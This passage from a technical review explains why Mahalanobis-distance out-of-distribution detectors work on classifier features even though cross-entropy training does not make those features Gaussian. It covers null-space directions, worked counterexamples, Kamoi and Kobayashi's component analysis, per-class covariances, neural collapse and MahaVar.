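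This allows a feature vector to lie far from its class mean while adding little to the loss. *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification* points out that the classifier will still be correct if the other class means are further from the vector. Even a network that computes its probabilities from a Gaussian mixture instead of a softmax layer can give the correct class a high probability while the features are far from every Gaussian centre, as Wan, Chen and colleagues (2020) note in *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification*. They therefore add a loss term that penalises this distance.

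The gradient also lies in a subspace of at most $C-1$ dimensions, where $C$ is the number of classes, because it is a combination of the differences $w_k - w_y$. Let $v$ be a direction perpendicular to all of these differences. Moving from $z$ to $z + tv$ adds the same amount, $t\,w_y^\top v$, to every logit, so the softmax probabilities and the loss do not change, however large $t$ is.

The 34-layer ResNet has 512 penultimate features. When it is trained on CIFAR-10, the weight differences span at most nine dimensions, so the loss is constant along at least 503 dimensions. On CIFAR-100, it is constant along at least 413. SwinV2-B on ImageNet has 1,024 features and 1,000 classes, so the guaranteed minimum is only 25. A network with fewer features than classes may have no such dimensions, in which case only the argument about $g$ applies.

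Training can still affect the features in these directions indirectly. The optimiser changes the network's parameters, not individual feature vectors, so an update that improves the logits may also shift the features in these directions. The class weights also change during training, and so do the directions they span. Initialisation, architecture and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) influence the features too. None of these mechanisms has a Gaussian distribution as its target.

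A Mahalanobis detector measures distance along every feature direction, including those the classifier ignores, and OOD inputs can differ from the training data in these directions. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) splits each feature vector into a part within the span of the class weights and a perpendicular part that has no effect on the logits. It describes an earlier experiment in which researchers changed an image drastically while keeping the change in its features almost entirely within the perpendicular part. The resulting image looked like none of the training images, but the classifier remained confident.

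The same split gives a simple detector called NuSA, which measures the fraction of a feature vector's length that lies within the span of the class weights. For a network trained on ImageNet, with Textures as the OOD dataset, Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.5%, higher than that of any score they computed from logits or softmax probabilities. NuSA did less well on iNaturalist, which they attribute to its lack of class-specific information. Directions outside the span can therefore be useful for detection, which makes the distribution of features along them more important to a Mahalanobis detector. But the loss has the least direct influence on this part of the distribution.

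### No preferred feature length

Within the span of the weight differences, the loss does act on the features, but it does not favour any finite length. Ignore the biases and multiply a feature vector by a factor $t$. With $m_k = (w_y-w_k)^\top z$, the lead of the correct class's logit over that of class $k$, the loss becomes

$$L(tz) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{k\ne y} e^{-t\,m_k}\Big).$$

If the example is correctly classified, every $m_k$ is positive, so the loss falls as $t$ grows and approaches zero without reaching it. Yuan and colleagues prove this for fixed class weights. In the earlier softmax example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, making the feature vector four times as long reduces the loss from 0.41 to 0.018, and making it ten times as long reduces it to 0.00005. The same holds with biases if the weights alone favour the correct class.

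Lengthening the feature vector of a correctly classified example lowers the cross-entropy loss, but this effect fades quickly. Yuan and colleagues give an example with ten classes, unit-length class weights at least 90 degrees apart, and a feature vector pointing along the correct class's weight. At a length of 10, they calculate a probability above 0.999 for the correct class, so the gradient is close to zero. A feature vector's final length can therefore depend on how early in training the network classified the example confidently and how far updates for other examples moved the vector afterward. There is no reason for these lengths to have the distribution they would have if each class were Gaussian.

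*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses logistic regression without regularisation on data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. No finite set of weights minimises the loss, so the weights keep growing while their direction slowly converges to the one with the largest margin between the classes. The theorem treats the features as fixed, but in a network each logit depends on the product of weights and features, so either can grow. Yuan and colleagues argue that weight decay restrains the class weights, which leaves the length and angle of the features as the main ways to reduce the loss.

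They also trained a small network on the MNIST handwritten digits. With ordinary cross-entropy, the average feature norm was 317. Adding a center loss, which penalises the distance from each feature vector to its class centre, reduced the average norm to 192 and slightly increased accuracy. Accurate classification therefore did not require such long feature vectors in this experiment.

*Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification* plots the features of a network trained on MNIST whose penultimate layer has only two features. The classes roughly follow a Gaussian mixture under the paper's own loss, but not under ordinary cross-entropy. Ten classes have very little room in two dimensions, so the plot is weak evidence about networks with hundreds of features. But it shows that cross-entropy can produce an accurate classifier without making the features of each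 class Gaussian.

Weight decay and long training can draw the features of each class together, as in neural collapse. But a tight cluster need not be Gaussian, and its shape still affects the Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the remaining variance, however small.

### Features after a ReLU

Many convolutional networks apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU) just before computing the penultimate features. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The DenseNet and ResNet in the 2018 experiments then average the ReLU outputs, so their penultimate features are never negative.

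A Gaussian variable with positive variance always has some chance of being negative, so nonnegative features cannot be exactly Gaussian. The size of the mismatch depends on how many standard deviations a feature's mean within a class is above zero. If the mean is three standard deviations above zero, a Gaussian would put only 0.13% of the values below zero, and the error may not matter. If the mean is one standard deviation above zero, a Gaussian would put 16% of them there. A feature that responds to a pattern found mainly in other classes may be close to zero for most images of a class and large for a few, which makes its distribution skewed, like that of the exponential classes above.

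Vision transformers usually end with layer normalisation, which allows negative values but, before its learned rescaling, gives every feature vector a mean entry of zero and almost the same length. The vectors therefore lie very close to a sphere, whereas Gaussian vectors vary in length. The rescaling multiplies each feature by one constant and adds another, which cannot make a non-Gaussian distribution Gaussian.

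No real dataset is exactly Gaussian, so these facts alone don't justify rejecting the detector. A departure from the Gaussian assumption matters only if it changes which inputs the detector accepts.

### A worked counterexample

Suppose two classes are equally common and there are two features, $u$ and $v$. Within each class, $u$ is Gaussian with variance 1, and its mean is 3 in one class and $-3$ in the other. The feature $v$ is independent of both $u$ and the class. It equals $+7$ with probability 0.01 and $-7$ with probability 0.01. Otherwise it is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.02 (standard deviation 0.14).

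Only $u$ carries information about the class, and the log-odds between the classes are $6u$. A softmax layer with weights $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$ and no biases therefore gives exactly the right probabilities. The difference between the weight vectors is $(6,0)$, so the gradient of the loss has no component along $v$.

With unlimited data, a Mahalanobis detector estimates the class means as $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$. The variance of $v$ is $0.02\times 49 + 0.98\times 0.02 = 0.9996$, although 98% of its values come from a core with variance $0.02$. The estimated shared covariance matrix is nearly the identity, which is the true covariance of both classes.

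The detector needs a squared-distance threshold of about 4.7 to accept 95% of ID inputs, compared with 5.99 under the chi-squared law. Both thresholds give the same decisions for the following points.

| Point $(u,v)$ | Position in the true distribution | Squared distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,0)$ | Centre of a class | 0 | Accept |
| $(3,2)$ | 14 core standard deviations from the centre, where there are practically no ID inputs | 4 | Accept |
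| $(3,7)$ | Among the 2% of ID inputs with $v=\pm7$ | 49 | Reject |

The true density at $(3,2)$ is about $10^{43}$ times lower than at the class centre, yet the detector accepts this point and rejects every ID input with $v = 7$ or $v = -7$. The few distant values raised the variance estimate fifty-fold, so a displacement of 14 core standard deviations equals only two estimated standard deviations.

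A violation of the Gaussian assumption can be harmful or harmless, depending on where the OOD features lie. Suppose that the OOD inputs have the same distribution of $u$ as the training data, but $v$ is always 2 or $-2$. The Mahalanobis detector then has an FPR95 of about 59%, although its AUROC is about 95%. A detector that used the true distribution would separate the two groups almost perfectly. If the OOD inputs were instead at $v = \pm5$, their squared distance would be at least 25 and the Mahalanobis detector would reject them all.

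The 2018 accuracy check would not reveal the problem, because the nearest-mean rule and the softmax layer both classify by the sign of $u$ and are correct 99.87% of the time.

### Ways in which features can violate the assumption

Features trained with cross-entropy can violate the assumption of Gaussian classes with a shared covariance in several ways. These violations can occur together, but they affect the Mahalanobis score differently.

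- A class can have a non-Gaussian shape, for example because it is skewed or bounded. Points at the same Mahalanobis distance may then have different densities. In the exponential class with mean 1, the values 0 and 2 are equally far from the mean, but the density at 0 is 7.4 times as high.
- A class can have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian with the same variance. Squared distances then vary more than the chi-squared law predicts. In the worked example, squared distances to the correct class mean average 2, as they should, but their variance is 49 instead of 4.
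- A class can consist of several clusters, and its mean may lie in the empty space between them. If a class has two equally large clusters centred at $-5$ and $5$ along some direction, each with variance 1, its total variance in that direction is 26. The midpoint contributes nothing to the squared distance, while the centre of each cluster contributes 0.96, so the detector ranks the empty midpoint as more familiar.
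- The classes can have unequal covariances, even if each one is Gaussian. With variances of 1 and 9 and equally common classes, the shared variance is 5. A point three standard deviations from the mean of the narrow class has a squared distance of 1.8, while a point three standard deviations from the mean of the wide class has one of 16.2. The detector is too lenient around the narrow class and too strict around the wide one. Features that vary mainly in length can cause this violation, because each class is then stretched along its own direction from the origin.

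## 2020: the shared covariance is rejected and the score's success explained

Kamoi and Kobayashi, in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, argued that softmax classifiers stretch each class's features along its own direction from the origin. They therefore considered the shared covariance implausible, yet the detector built on it had the best published results for trained classifiers. They attributed its success to information in parts of the features that hardly matter for classification.

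### Features that spread out from the origin

Because a softmax layer compares inner products, features of one class can have very different lengths as long as they point in roughly the same direction. Kamoi and Kobayashi trained a convolutional network on MNIST with only two features in its penultimate layer and plotted them. The classes spread outwards from the centre, and the contours of the fitted Mahalanobis distance did not follow their shapes.

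An idealised example shows that a shared covariance can lose all trace of the classes' elongation. Suppose ten equally large classes lie at equal angles around the origin in two dimensions, each with variance 9 along its own direction and 1 across it. The average of the ten covariance matrices is five times the identity, so the fitted contours are circles and the squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared Euclidean distance divided by five.

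A detector with such a poor model should have no advantage in two dimensions, so Kamoi and Kobayashi suspected that its success depended on having many dimensions. They hypothesized that a few directions hold nearly all the variance and the information about classes, while the others help reveal OOD inputs.

### Splitting the score by direction

They tested this on the 512 penultimate features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD dataset. They subtracted the nearest class mean from each feature vector and ordered the principal components (the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix) by variance. The first nine components held about 70% of the variance. SVHN features varied more than CIFAR-10 features even along components where the training features hardly varied.

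A partial Mahalanobis distance keeps only the terms for a chosen set $S$ of components:

$$D_{c,S}^2(z) = \sum_{j \in S} \frac{\left(u_j^\top (z-\hat\mu_c)\right)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Kamoi and Kobayashi compared the nine highest-variance components with the other 503. They also tested a marginal score, the distance to the overall mean under a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features without labels. None of these scores used other layers or input perturbation.

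| Score | Components | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 1 to 512 | 93.92 |
| Mahalanobis | 1 to 9 | 88.09 |
| Mahalanobis | 10 to 512 | 94.05 |
| Marginal Mahalanobis | 1 to 512 | 93.92 |
| Marginal Mahalanobis | 10 to 512 | 93.94 |
| Euclidean distance | – | 89.33 |

Leaving out the nine components with the most variance cost nothing. Using only those nine gave a slightly worse result than Euclidean distance.

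Classification showed the opposite pattern. A logistic regression on all the components classified 94.1% of images correctly, and one on the first nine did equally well. With components 10 to 512, the accuracy was 20.5%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

The accuracies and the class-based AUROCs are not based on exactly the same components. For the classification experiment, Kamoi and Kobayashi did not subtract the class means from the data, so differences between classes contributed to the variance. The AUROC that matches the 20.5% accuracy is therefore the marginal score's 93.94%. It also supports the conclusion that 503 components with little information about the class were enough to match the full detector.

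They call the choice of nine arbitrary, but nine is also the most dimensions that the differences between ten class means can span. Because they don't subtract the class means, the first nine components probably capture most of the separation between classes.

### Why low-variance directions help

The eigenvector form of the distance explains the result. It divides the squared deviation along each eigenvector by the variance $\lambda_j$, so training features, measured from their own class mean, contribute one on average in every direction. OOD features that spread $r$ times as widely in some direction contribute about $r^2$ there, even if $\lambda_j$ is small. Euclidean distance does not divide by $\lambda_j$, so the few high-variance directions dominate it.

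The number of low-variance directions matters as much as their weight. Suppose the features are Gaussian and independent, and OOD features spread 1.5 times as widely as ID features in all 512 directions. The nine high-variance directions then add an average of 20 to the squared Mahalanobis distance for OOD inputs and 9 for ID inputs, a gap of 2.7 ID standard deviations. The other 503 add 1,132 and 503, a gap of almost 20 standard deviations. This would separate OOD from ID inputs almost perfectly, but the real network's AUROC is 94%, so its features evidently depart from this ideal case.

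This fits the fact that cross-entropy is constant along at least 503 of this network's 512 feature dimensions, so the loss does nothing to keep unfamiliar images close to the class means along those dimensions.

### One Gaussian for all classes

The marginal score's result is the stronger evidence against the Gaussian explanation. This score models all the features as a single Gaussian, which is plainly wrong because they form ten well-separated clusters, yet it matched the class-based score to two decimal places.

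Whitening the features with the shared covariance shows why the two scores can agree so closely. The ten whitened class means span at most nine dimensions around the overall mean, and the spread of the means adds to the marginal covariance only in those dimensions. In the other 503, both scores sum the same squared coordinates. The scores can differ only in the nine dimensions that separate the class means, which contributed little against SVHN.

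The agreement also held for the full detector with several layers and input perturbation. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested 18 combinations of network, ID dataset and OOD dataset, tuning the detectors on images from the same OOD dataset used in the test. The two AUROCs never differed by more than 0.8 points. A high AUROC in these experiments is therefore not evidence that the classes are Gaussian, since a model without classes does equally well.

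### Adding ODIN

If the Mahalanobis score relies mainly on directions that contribute little to classification, it should complement a score based on softmax probabilities. Kamoi and Kobayashi added the ODIN score as an input to the logistic regression that combines the layers. When they tuned on the same OOD dataset used for testing, the marginal score's performance was already close to 100%, and adding ODIN improved it by at most 1.7 points.

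A harder test used SVHN for tuning and other datasets for evaluation. The AUROCs, in percent, were as follows.

| Network and ID dataset | OOD dataset | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Marginal | Marginal with ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.3 | 96.5 | 92.9 | 98.8 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 94.1 | 98.4 | 93.0 | 99.4 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 68.2 | 71.9 | 74.1 | 86.3 |
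| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 66.3 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 84.5 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 82.9 | 87.8 | 89.4 | 96.4 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 81.1 | 86.1 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 57.0 | 58.4 | 85.1 | 70.0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 51.7 | 43.4 | 76.7 | 56.4 |

Adding ODIN raised the AUROC by 6 to 13 points in six of the eight cases, which suggests that the two scores carry different information. A sharper test would be to add ODIN to a score restricted to the high-variance directions, where the gain should be smaller if the explanation is right.

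When the logistic regression was tuned on SVHN, adding ODIN lowered the AUROC by 15 and 20 points for ResNet on CIFAR-100. The class-based and marginal scores also differed by up to 33 points, although they were nearly equal when tuned on the OOD dataset used for testing. The weights learned from SVHN probably transferred badly. Tuning on adversarial images could be even worse. For ResNet on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD dataset, adding ODIN then reduced the marginal score's AUROC from 88.4% to 34.7%. Kamoi and Kobayashi point out that adversarial attacks manipulate the softmax confidence that ODIN relies on.

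They also examined the detector's input perturbation, which is meant to move features towards the nearest class mean. On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it changed the features of SVHN images more than those of CIFAR-10 images. Small steps therefore brought the SVHN images closer, but larger steps quickly increased their distance again. At a step size of 0.01, the average distance was still below its original value for CIFAR-10 images but far above it for SVHN images, which separated the two datasets more clearly and improved detection. In several other combinations of network and dataset, perturbation brought no improvement.

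### One covariance per class

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019), Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues at Intel Labs also rejected the shared covariance, but tried to replace it. They trained a small network to distinguish two MNIST digits and plotted its two logits, which formed clusters with visibly different shapes. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, they then compared a shared covariance with a separate covariance for each class and with Gaussian mixtures, which allow several clusters per class. Separate covariances raised the AUROC by an average of 1.5 points at the outermost layer they tested, and by 6 and 9 points at the next two layers inwards. Mixtures gave similar gains. These averages include adversarial images as well as OOD datasets.

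The follow-up by Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, plotted three penultimate features for four MNIST digits. One class spreads mainly along a single axis while the others do not. This shows unequal covariances in a very small network, though the argument rests on the plot rather than a statistic. Later, *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) compared the covariance matrices of all pairs of ImageNet classes and found differences systematically larger than sampling error would produce if the true matrices were equal.

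Ndiour and colleagues moved from LDA to QDA, giving each class its own Gaussian. Their detector first reduces the dimension of the features, using either ordinary principal components or a nonlinear version, kernel PCA. It then scores an input by its log-density, including the determinant term that can be dropped in LDA. A second score, the reconstruction error, measures how much of the feature vector the reduction discards. The table gives AUROCs in percent for the layer nearest the output, using ordinary principal components.

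| ID dataset | OOD dataset | Largest softmax probability | Shared covariance | Separate covariances | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.4 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 94.0 | 95.1 | 95.5 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 74.3 | 73.6 | 81.1 | 76.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 84.7 | 90.6 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 96.8 | 96.0 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 92.5 | 92.5 | 97.1 | 96.0 |

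For the CIFAR-10 network, separate covariances made almost no difference, which agrees with Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that the details of the class model hardly mattered there. The gains were 4.5 and 4.6 points for the SVHN network and reached 7.5 points in one of the two CIFAR-100 cases. At the next layer inwards in the CIFAR-10 network, however, separate covariances raised the AUROC against LSUN from 72.5% to 86.0%.

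Either the separate covariances or the dimensionality reduction could have produced the gains, because the QDA detector worked in a reduced feature space and the shared-covariance detector worked in the original one. Ndiour and colleagues also used Tiny ImageNet as an auxiliary OOD dataset to help choose the settings of the reduction.

The reconstruction error gives some independent support to the explanation based on low-variance directions. For the 512 penultimate features of the CIFAR-10 network, 29 principal components account for 99.5% of the variance. With ordinary principal components, the reconstruction error is the length of the part of the feature vector in the discarded directions. This length alone detected SVHN images as OOD better than either Gaussian model did.

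### Beyond CIFAR-10 and SVHN

House numbers look very different from animals and vehicles, so SVHN is an easy test of whether low-variance directions are useful. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, repeated the experiments with a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD dataset. The marginal score's AUROC was 52.88%, barely better than guessing, while the class-based score's was about 75%. A partial score peaked at 79.72% with the 76 highest-variance directions and declined as they added more. Removing the highest-variance directions also reduced the AUROC.

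For these datasets, the low-variance directions mostly added noise. The two scores can differ only in the dimensions that separate the class means, of which CIFAR-100 has at most 99, so those dimensions must account for the 22-point gap. The conclusion that class information hardly matters therefore does not extend to near-OOD inputs.

Image artefacts may also partly explain the near-perfect AUROCs on two far-OOD datasets, LSUN and Tiny ImageNet. Liang and colleagues had created widely used versions of both by shrinking the images to 32 by 32 pixels. *CSI* (2020) reports that faulty resizing left artefacts that make these images easy to detect from simple input statistics. The SVHN experiments do not have this problem.

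The version that uses only the last features did reasonably well in a broader comparison. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested it with a 34-layer ResNet on 16 pairs of small-image datasets, without tuning on OOD data. Its AUROC was higher than ODIN's on 12 pairs and higher than that of the largest softmax probability on 14. But with a tenth of the training data, it beat ODIN on only three pairs. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of estimating the covariance.

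Low-variance directions were also useful for finding defects in photographs of industrial products and materials. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, took features from an EfficientNet trained on ImageNet and fitted one Gaussian to the defect-free images of each category. Using all 272 features from the best layer gave an average AUROC of 96.7%. Discarding the components that held the last 1% of the variance lowered it to 93.4%, while keeping only those components gave 96.1%.

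The good ranking did not mean the Gaussian model was accurate. Rippel and colleagues also set thresholds from the chi-squared distribution. A threshold meant to reject 0.3% of normal images rejected 13.5% with a small EfficientNet and 44.7% with a larger one. They attribute this to having too little data for the number of dimensions, though non-Gaussian features could also cause it.

For text, the pattern depended on the network and its training. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify requests to a dialogue system into 150 types. In the fine-tuned model, OOD requests stood out in the components after the 150th. Neither RoBERTa before fine-tuning nor a trained convolutional network showed this pattern. With the fine-tuned model, the class-based, marginal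 and partial scores performed about equally well, and all did much better than Euclidean distance.

More recent work also examines individual directions, including the analysis of large models by Janiak and colleagues. *MaRS* (2026), which applies the Mahalanobis distance to residuals instead of features, measured the ratio of OOD to ID deviation size along each component. On average, this ratio was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance components as in the high-variance ones.

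Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the marginal Mahalanobis score's advantage over Euclidean distance depends on how a network learns its features. They compared an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy with two metric-learning networks, which learn to compare examples by distance or similarity. All three had the same small convolutional architecture and learned from Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, with EMNIST characters as the OOD inputs. On the classifier's features, the marginal Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 80.7%, against 47.5% for Euclidean distance. Euclidean distance did better on both metric-learning networks, with 84.7% against 80.3% on one and 72.4% against 57.5% on the other.

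## Neural collapse and losses that reshape the classes

The length of training also affects how well a classifier's features suit a Mahalanobis detector. Cross-entropy has no term that pulls features towards their class means, but long training usually gathers them there. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks after they had stopped making errors on the training data. They call this period the terminal phase of training, and they call the pattern that emerges in it neural collapse.

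### The four properties

Let $\mu_c$ be the mean feature vector of class $c$, $\mu_G$ the mean over all the training data, and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance of features around their own class means. This is the shared covariance that a Mahalanobis detector estimates. Neural collapse has four properties:

- The variation within classes vanishes: $\Sigma_W \to 0$.
- The class means spread out evenly. The vectors $\mu_c-\mu_G$ approach equal length, and for every pair of different classes

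$$\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top(\mu_{c'}-\mu_G)}{\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|\,\|\mu_{c'}-\mu_G\|} \to -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

- Each class's weight vector in the last layer points in the same direction as $\mu_c-\mu_G$.
- The classifier chooses the class whose mean is nearest in Euclidean distance.

The value $-1/(C-1)$ is the lowest cosine that every pair of $C$ vectors can share. If every pair of $C$ unit vectors has cosine $q$, the squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)q$, which cannot be negative, so $q$ is at least $-1/(C-1)$. At this minimum, three classes are 120 degrees apart, ten classes 96.4 degrees and 1,000 classes 90.06 degrees. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short.

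Collapse is a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that it begins before the terminal phase and then continues gradually, and *MahaVar* describes perfect collapse as rare in practice. The degree also depends on the dataset. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks on eight datasets that each cover a single visual domain, such as tissue slides or satellite images. In five of the datasets, variation within classes made up at most 7% of the total variance of the features. It made up 65% for images of yoga poses, 77% for waste and 90% for rocks. The paper attributes the high values for rocks and waste to the variety of images within each class.

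Collapse on the training images may not extend to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the original finding on training data, but reports that the test features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 failed to collapse. A Mahalanobis detector estimates its covariance from training features and then scores test features. If test features have twice the standard deviation of training features around the class means in all 512 directions, their squared distances to their own class means average 2,048 instead of 512, and a threshold taken from the chi-squared law would reject nearly all of them. AUROC and FPR95 would not reveal this, because evaluators compute them by comparing ID test inputs with OOD inputs. If the ratio of test spread to training spread differs between directions, the detector also gives the directions the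 wrong weights for test data, which can change how it ranks the inputs.

### What shrinking classes do to the distance

Suppose first that the estimated covariance shrinks by the same factor $a$ in every direction, while the class means and the test features stay where they are. Every squared distance is then divided by $a$:

$$(z-\mu_c)^\top (a\Sigma_W)^{-1}(z-\mu_c) = \frac{1}{a}\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_W^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

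With $a = 0.01$, all distances become 100 times as large, but the ranking of inputs stays the same, so AUROC and FPR95 do not change. The size of the classes alone therefore does not affect either metric.

In a real network, the test features move as well. If ID features end up ten times closer to their class means, the covariance shrinks by a factor of 100 and their squared Mahalanobis distances do not change. The effect on detection then depends on the OOD features. If they also end up ten times closer, their scores stay the same. If they stay where they were, their squared distances grow 100-fold and they become much easier to detect. If training brings them more than ten times closer, they become harder to detect.

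Uniform shrinkage does not make a class more Gaussian. If every feature vector moves nine tenths of the way to its class mean, a skewed class stays skewed and a class with two clusters keeps both. A normality test that is unaffected by scale would give the same result before and after.

Unequal shrinkage can change the ranking. For example, suppose there are two features and the class mean is at the origin, and let $A = (3,1)$ and $B = (1,2)$.

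| Variances of the two features | Squared distance of $A$ | Squared distance of $B$ | More familiar point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | $B$ |
| 0.04 and 0.04 | 250 | 125 | $B$ |
| 1 and 0.04 | 34 | 101 | $A$ |

Features can easily collapse more in some directions than in others, because cross-entropy acts directly only on the directions that separate the classes. Influences such as weight decay affect the other directions indirectly.

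As variances approach zero, the inverse covariance also becomes unstable. An estimation error of 0.000001 hardly matters for a variance of 0.1, but it can double a variance of 0.000001, which halves that direction's contribution to the squared distance. Implementations therefore often add a small constant, called a ridge, to every variance before inverting the matrix. *MahaVar* uses a ridge of 0.001. In a direction with variance 0.00001, a displacement of 0.01 contributes 10 to the squared distance without this ridge and about 0.1 with it.

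A fixed ridge also breaks the scaling rule. In directions whose variance is far below the ridge, the weights are all close to one divided by the ridge, so the detector measures almost ordinary Euclidean distance. This can affect many directions if the feature vectors have length one, because the variances of their coordinates then add up to at most 1. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so their average variance is below 0.0005, less than half of MahaVar's ridge. If the classes tighten further, the score depends even less on the covariance and on whether the classes are Gaussian.

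### Collapse and the spread of distances across classes

An ordinary Mahalanobis score uses only the distance to the nearest class. *MahaVar* normalises the features to length one and adds to this score a multiple of the variance of the squared Mahalanobis distances to all $C$ class means. An ID input should be close to one mean and far from the rest, which gives a higher variance than for an input about equally far from all the means.

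The theory behind this assumes partial neural collapse. The class means form an exact simplex, with distance $K$ between every pair, and every ID feature lies within a distance $\varepsilon < K/2$ of its class mean. These assumptions don't require Gaussian classes, and an exactly Gaussian class would violate them, since a Gaussian gives some probability to points farther than $\varepsilon$ from its mean.

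The result is simplest for complete collapse, where $\varepsilon = 0$. The squared Euclidean distance from an ID feature to its own class mean is then 0, and the distance to each of the other $C-1$ means is $K^2$. The variance of these numbers is

$$V_0 = \frac{(C-1)K^4}{C^2}.$$

For larger $\varepsilon$, the theorem gives the bounds

$$V_0(1-\gamma)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}_c\big[\|z-\mu_c\|^2\big] \;\le\; V_0(1+\gamma)^2 + \frac{2\varepsilon^2K^2(C-2)}{C}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sqrt{\frac{2C}{C-1}} .$$

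With ten classes and $K=1$, complete collapse gives a variance of 0.09. If features can lie up to 0.1 from their class mean, the variance is between 0.065 and 0.135.

A second theorem compares ID with OOD inputs. It applies to features centred on $\mu_G$ and scaled to length one, so that the class means have some length $R \le 1$. An OOD input is certain to have a lower variance than every ID input if the absolute cosine between its feature vector and each class mean is below $(R-\varepsilon)/\sqrt{C-1}$. Even under complete collapse, with $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$, this limit is 0.33 for ten classes and 0.03 for 1,000. With 1,000 classes, the OOD feature vector must be within two degrees of perpendicular to every class mean for the theorem to apply.

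Inputs that meet this condition are also easy for the ordinary score. MahaVar's appendix proves that the nearest-class distance already ranks them correctly, so the variance term can improve the ranking only for other inputs. For those, a more useful result is the exact formula

$$\mathrm{Var}_c\big[\|z-\mu_c\|^2\big] = \frac{4R^2\rho}{C-1},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the feature vector's squared length that lies in the span of the class means. The variance thus measures almost the same thing as the NuSA score, which uses the span of the class weights. Under complete collapse the two spans coincide. An OOD input can lie closer to a class mean than some ID input does, and a large enough weight on the variance will still correct the order if the OOD input has a smaller $\rho$. On average, $\rho$ was higher for ID than for OOD inputs in all 22 combinations of network and datasets with at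 least as many features as classes.

The proofs use Euclidean distance, whereas the detector uses Mahalanobis distance. MahaVar notes that a similar bound holds for Mahalanobis distance, but this requires the class means to be equally far apart after whitening. Means that are equally far apart before whitening may not be afterwards if the covariance differs between the directions that separate the classes.

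A network also needs enough features for its class means to form a simplex, in which they are all equally far apart. $C$ equidistant points need $C-1$ dimensions, so 1,000 classes need 999. The vision transformer ViT-B has 768 features, so at most 769 means can be equidistant. The variance term raised its average AUROC on ImageNet by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for both ResNet-50 and Swin-B, which have 2,048 and 1,024 features. This difference is consistent with the theory, but the cause is uncertain because the comparison covers only three networks, which also differ in architecture.

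### Training with a Gaussian mixture loss

Instead of waiting for long training to gather the classes, a loss function can build a class model into training. The large-margin Gaussian mixture loss, from *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*, replaces the softmax layer with one Gaussian per class. The network learns a mean $\mu_k$ and a diagonal covariance matrix $\Lambda_k$ for each class. With $d_k = \tfrac12(z-\mu_k)^\top\Lambda_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$, the loss for an example of class $y$ is

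$$L = -\ln\frac{|\Lambda_y|^{-1/2}e^{-(1+\alpha)d_y}}{|\Lambda_y|^{-1/2}e^{-(1+\alpha)d_y}+\sum_{k\neq y}|\Lambda_k|^{-1/2}e^{-d_k}} \;+\; \beta\left(d_y+\tfrac12\ln|\Lambda_y|\right).$$

The fraction is the probability of the correct class under the Gaussian model, except that the factor $1+\alpha$ increases the distance to the correct class, which creates a margin. With $\alpha = 1$ and equal covariances, the squared distance from the feature vector to its own class mean must be less than half the squared distance to any other class mean for the correct class to score highest. The term with weight $\beta$ is the negative log-likelihood of the feature under its own class, up to a constant. If all the covariances are the identity matrix, this term is the same as center loss.

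The likelihood term pulls each feature vector towards its class mean, a pull that ordinary cross-entropy lacks. Once the network is confident about an example, the gradient of the classification term fades, but the likelihood term's gradient, $\beta\Lambda_y^{-1}(z-\mu_y)$, remains.

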